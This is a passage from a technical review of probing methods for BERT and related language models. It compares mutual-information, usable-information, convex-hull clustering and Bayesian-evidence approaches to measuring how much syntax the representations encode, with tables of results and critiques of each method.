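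Pimentel and colleagues favor the strongest available probe because it gives the tightest bound on how much information a representation contains about a linguistic property. On this view, a linear probe that scores below an MLP gives a looser bound on the same information.

Their second result is that every layer of BERT contains exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, provided that different sentences always get different vectors. A layer computes its vectors from the sentence by a fixed rule, and no fixed rule can add information about the label, a principle known as the data-processing inequality. The layer loses no information either, because one could in principle work backward from the vectors to the sentence. This also holds for a network with random weights, under the same condition.

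For a single word's vector, the argument requires the stronger assumption that the vector differs in every sentence. This is plausible for BERT but false for GPT-2, because GPT-2's vectors don't depend on later words.

### What BERT adds to static vectors

Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much more information multilingual BERT provides than fastText's static vectors in 11 languages. For each estimate they trained 50 MLPs with randomly chosen settings and kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data. The dependency probes received the vectors of a word and its head and predicted the relation. These are the results for six of the languages, in bits, with the gain as a share of H(T) in brackets:

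| Language | Tags: fastText loss | BERT loss | Gain | Dependency labels: fastText loss | BERT loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| English | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Finnish | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Korean | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 (8.7%) |
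| Turkish | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 (1.2%) |
| Urdu | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.30 (8.0%) |

BERT improves on fastText for tagging in only five of the 11 languages. For dependency labels, it improves in all 11, but never by more than 12% of H(T). Pimentel and colleagues take this to mean that BERT encodes little more syntax than a simple baseline.

The percentages understate BERT's contribution because they divide the gain by all the uncertainty about the label, most of which the words themselves resolve. In English, BERT's gain is 41% of the uncertainty that fastText leaves about tags and 55% of the uncertainty it leaves about dependency labels. Accuracy on the English dependency labels rises from 78% with fastText to 91% with BERT.

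If BERT's vector identifies the word, the negative gains cannot be true values, because a fastText vector depends only on the word and so cannot contain more information about the tag. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative figures to the difficulty of training the probes on limited data. In Turkish, the fastText probe reached a loss of 0.23 bits, so at least 0.13 of the BERT probe's 0.36 bits must be the probe's own error, even though it was the best of 50 probes. Using the best probe is sound advice for estimating mutual information, but its estimate can still be far from the true value.

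### Information that a probe can use

Hewitt and colleagues reply that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure because it doesn't account for how hard information is to extract. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, but the plain text is more useful. Similarly, a language model can do useful work without adding information, by making a word's part of speech easier to extract.

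Yilun Xu and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Choose a family V of allowed probes, such as all linear ones, and let H_V be the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach. The usable information is then

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If V is a smaller family of functions, computation can create usable information, so the data-processing inequality no longer holds.

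Suppose again that a vector has two entries, x and y, each 1 or −1, and that the label depends on whether they agree. If all four combinations are equally common, the vector contains one full bit about the label. An MLP can use the whole bit, but the best linear probe gives each label a probability of 50%, so it can use none. If the next layer adds a third entry equal to xy, a linear probe can use the whole bit too, although the mutual information between the vector and the label has not changed.

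Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is a separate question worth studying, and they call for a rigorous definition of it. They doubt that counting a probe's layers will provide one, since an MLP with a single hidden layer can represent almost any function if it has enough units. They also grant that simple probes may show whether information is structured so that later parts of a system can easily use it. But information need not be linearly extractable for a transformer to use it easily, because most of its layers contain an MLP.

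Usable information gives the claim of nonlinear storage an exact meaning, namely that an MLP can use something in the vectors that no linear probe can. A measured gap in loss is not quite the same quantity:

measured gap = gap in usable information + linear probe's shortfall − MLP's shortfall

A positive gap is ambiguous because it could come from a poorly fitted linear probe. If the MLP is wide enough to reproduce any linear probe, a negative gap must mean that the MLP's loss is higher than the best its family could achieve. This isn't necessarily true of an MLP as narrow as Li and Subramani's.

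Memorized words also count as usable information. If an MLP can store the tags of 10,000 words and a linear probe can store only 3,000, the MLP can use more information even if the vectors encode nothing about grammar. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which uses the same measure, notes that estimating it assumes training and test data from the same distribution. Testing a probe on words it hasn't seen deliberately breaks that assumption. Such a test therefore doesn't measure usable information, but it is closer to what most people mean when they ask whether a model stores grammar nonlinearly.

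Usable information also does not reflect how many examples a probe needs, whereas Voita and Titov's description length does. Hewitt and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary.

How much context seems to add depends on the probe family and the probe's input. Using linear probes on ELMo's first layer, Hewitt and colleagues find that context adds 0.22 bits of information about part of speech, 0.25 about entities and 1.00 about dependency labels. The last figure is almost twice what Pimentel and colleagues found for English with much stronger probes. But Pimentel and colleagues' probe sees the word's head as well as the word itself, so static vectors leave less for context to explain than in Hewitt and colleagues' setup, where the probe sees only the word. The two studies also use different models and corpora.

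### Counting clusters instead of training a probe

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, tried to avoid the choice of probe by studying how the vectors lie in space. Their method groups the training examples as follows:

1. Make every example a cluster of its own.
2. Find the two closest clusters with the same label, measuring from center to center.
3. Merge them if the merged cluster's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all its points, does not overlap any cluster with a different label. Otherwise mark the pair as unmergeable.
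4. Repeat until no more pairs can merge.

To check whether two clusters overlap, the method searches for a weight vector w and a constant b such that w·x + b is at least 1 for every point x in one cluster and at most −1 for every point x in the other. If such w and b exist, a flat boundary separates the clusters.

Zhou and Srikumar applied the method to five models and five tasks. Two tasks concern prepositions: their semantic role in the sentence and their function, which is the meaning that the preposition itself expresses. Two more are part of speech and dependency labels, and the last is the relation between two nouns. For pairs, they joined the two vectors end to end. They also trained 21 classifiers on each set of vectors: logistic regression, four sizes of MLP-1 and 16 sizes of MLP-2. The table gives the test accuracy of the best classifier, averaged over ten runs, and its type:

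| Task | Labels | BERT, 12 layers | BERT, 24 layers | RoBERTa, 12 layers | RoBERTa, 24 layers | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition role | 46 | 77.5, MLP-2 | 72.3, linear | 79.9, linear | 77.7, linear | 76.7, linear |
| Preposition function | 40 | 86.3, MLP-1 | 82.8, MLP-1 | 89.9, MLP-1 | 87.7, MLP-2 | 86.9, linear |
| Part of speech | 17 | 94.1, MLP-2 | 89.5, MLP-2 | 95.0, MLP-2 | 94.3, MLP-1 | 95.1, MLP-1 |
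| Relation between nouns | 10 | 86.4, MLP-1 | 84.7, MLP-2 | 85.6, MLP-2 | 85.0, MLP-1 | 83.5, MLP-2 |
| Dependency label | 47 | 91.5, MLP-1 | 88.9, MLP-1 | 92.2, linear | 91.2, linear | 92.2, MLP-1 |

In 24 of the 25 cases, the number of clusters equals the number of labels. The exception is part of speech on the larger RoBERTa, with 1,487 clusters for 17 labels. Yet an MLP is the best classifier in 17 of the 24 cases where the numbers match. Zhou and Srikumar caution that the best classifier for separable data need not be linear.

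If no two labels' convex hulls overlap, nothing blocks a merge, and the method ends with one cluster per label. If it ends with more, at least two labels' hulls overlap, and no linear classifier can fit the training data perfectly. But the number of extra clusters does not measure how nonlinear the data are, because a few words inside another label's region can block many merges, and the method does not guarantee the smallest possible number of clusters. On the larger RoBERTa, a linear classifier still gets 99.97% of the training words right, missing about five of 16,860.

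One cluster per label also promises slightly less than it seems to. It means that a flat boundary can separate any two labels, so a classifier that compares labels two at a time and takes a vote will fit the training data. A linear probe with a softmax must do it with a single set of scores, which is not always possible. Consider six points in a plane:

- label A: (1, 0) and (0, 2)
- label B: (0, 1) and (−2, −2)
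- label C: (−1, −1) and (2, 0)

The line segments that join each label's points do not cross, so the method would find three clusters. Let a, b and c be the scores that a linear probe gives the three labels at a point. Whatever its weights,

(a − b)(0, 2) + (b − c)(−2, −2) + (c − a)(2, 0) + 2(a − c)(1, 0) + 2(b − a)(0, 1) + 2(c − b)(−1, −1) = 0

where each difference is taken at the point that follows it. To label all six points correctly, the probe would need every one of these differences to be positive, and positive numbers cannot add up to zero. Such arrangements are probably rare with hundreds of dimensions and few labels.

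The more practical problem is that training examples are easy to separate when the vectors are long. The preposition tasks have 4,282 training examples. With 46 roles, two roles of average frequency have about 186 examples between them, and each vector has at least 768 entries. In that many dimensions, a flat boundary can divide 186 points in any way, unless the points lie in some special arrangement. For most pairs of roles, separability is therefore almost no evidence of what the model encodes, and examples with random labels would probably be separable too. The result for part of speech is more informative, because two tags of average frequency have almost 2,000 examples between them.

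The classifier scores are also weaker evidence for nonlinearity than 18 wins for MLPs suggest. Twenty of the 21 candidates were MLPs, and Zhou and Srikumar chose the winner by its test accuracy, so an MLP was more likely to win by chance. The preposition tasks have only 457 test examples. On the role task with the smaller RoBERTa, logistic regression averages 79.9%, while single runs of the largest MLP-2 range from 78.1% to 81.2%, so one run could give a gap anywhere from −1.7 to 1.3 points. The least stable classifier, an MLP-2 on the larger BERT, varies by almost eight points between runs, whereas logistic regression never varies by more than 0.7.

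On the top layer of the smaller RoBERTa, logistic regression beats all 20 MLPs at labeling dependency relations in the English Web Treebank. Ray Choudhury and Kalra found that an MLP led by almost ten points on the same treebank with RoBERTa, but they averaged the two words' vectors instead of joining them. Their test set also excluded familiar pairs, though that had little effect on the lead. Averaging, rather than a nonlinear encoding of the relation, is therefore the most likely source of most of their gap.

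### Letting the data choose the probe

Immer and colleagues, whose paper first appeared as *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021), let Bayesian evidence, the probability of the observed labels averaged over a probe's possible weights, choose between a linear probe and MLPs with one or two hidden layers. The hidden layers have 100 units and use tanh, an S-shaped function, in place of the ReLU. The choices differ by type of task:

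| Task or vectors | Probe with the highest evidence |
|---|---|
| Labels of single words | seldom linear |
| Dependency labels | seldom linear |
| Random vectors, any task | always linear |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | always linear |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | always linear |

The result for random vectors indicates that model evidence does not favor an MLP merely because it is more flexible, whereas MLPs often gain several points of accuracy even on untrained encoders. The preference for hidden layers on words and dependency labels therefore supports a nonlinear encoding more strongly than an accuracy gap on the same tasks would.

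It is still not proof, partly because an MLP can raise its evidence by memorizing words that recur often enough. By the chain rule of probability, the evidence equals the product of the probabilities that the probe gives to each label after learning from all the previous ones. Memorizing a word doesn't help the MLP predict the label the first time the word appears, but it helps each time the word returns.

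The hidden layer can also change the evidence without tanh, because two successive weight matrices make some linear functions more plausible in advance than a single matrix does. Repeating Acs and colleagues' comparison of an MLP with and without its nonlinearity, but using evidence instead of accuracy, would show how much of the preference for MLPs depends on the nonlinearity. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) objects that, without such comparisons, a single number is not enough to distinguish between competing explanations of why one model or representation suits a task better than another.

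Immer and colleagues report that fastText sometimes suits a task better than BERT does. If BERT's vectors identify the word, fastText's cannot contain more information about the label, so under the information argument this result must be an error. The result can also be explained in terms of evidence, because a probe may need fewer examples or a simpler function to use the information in fastText's vectors.
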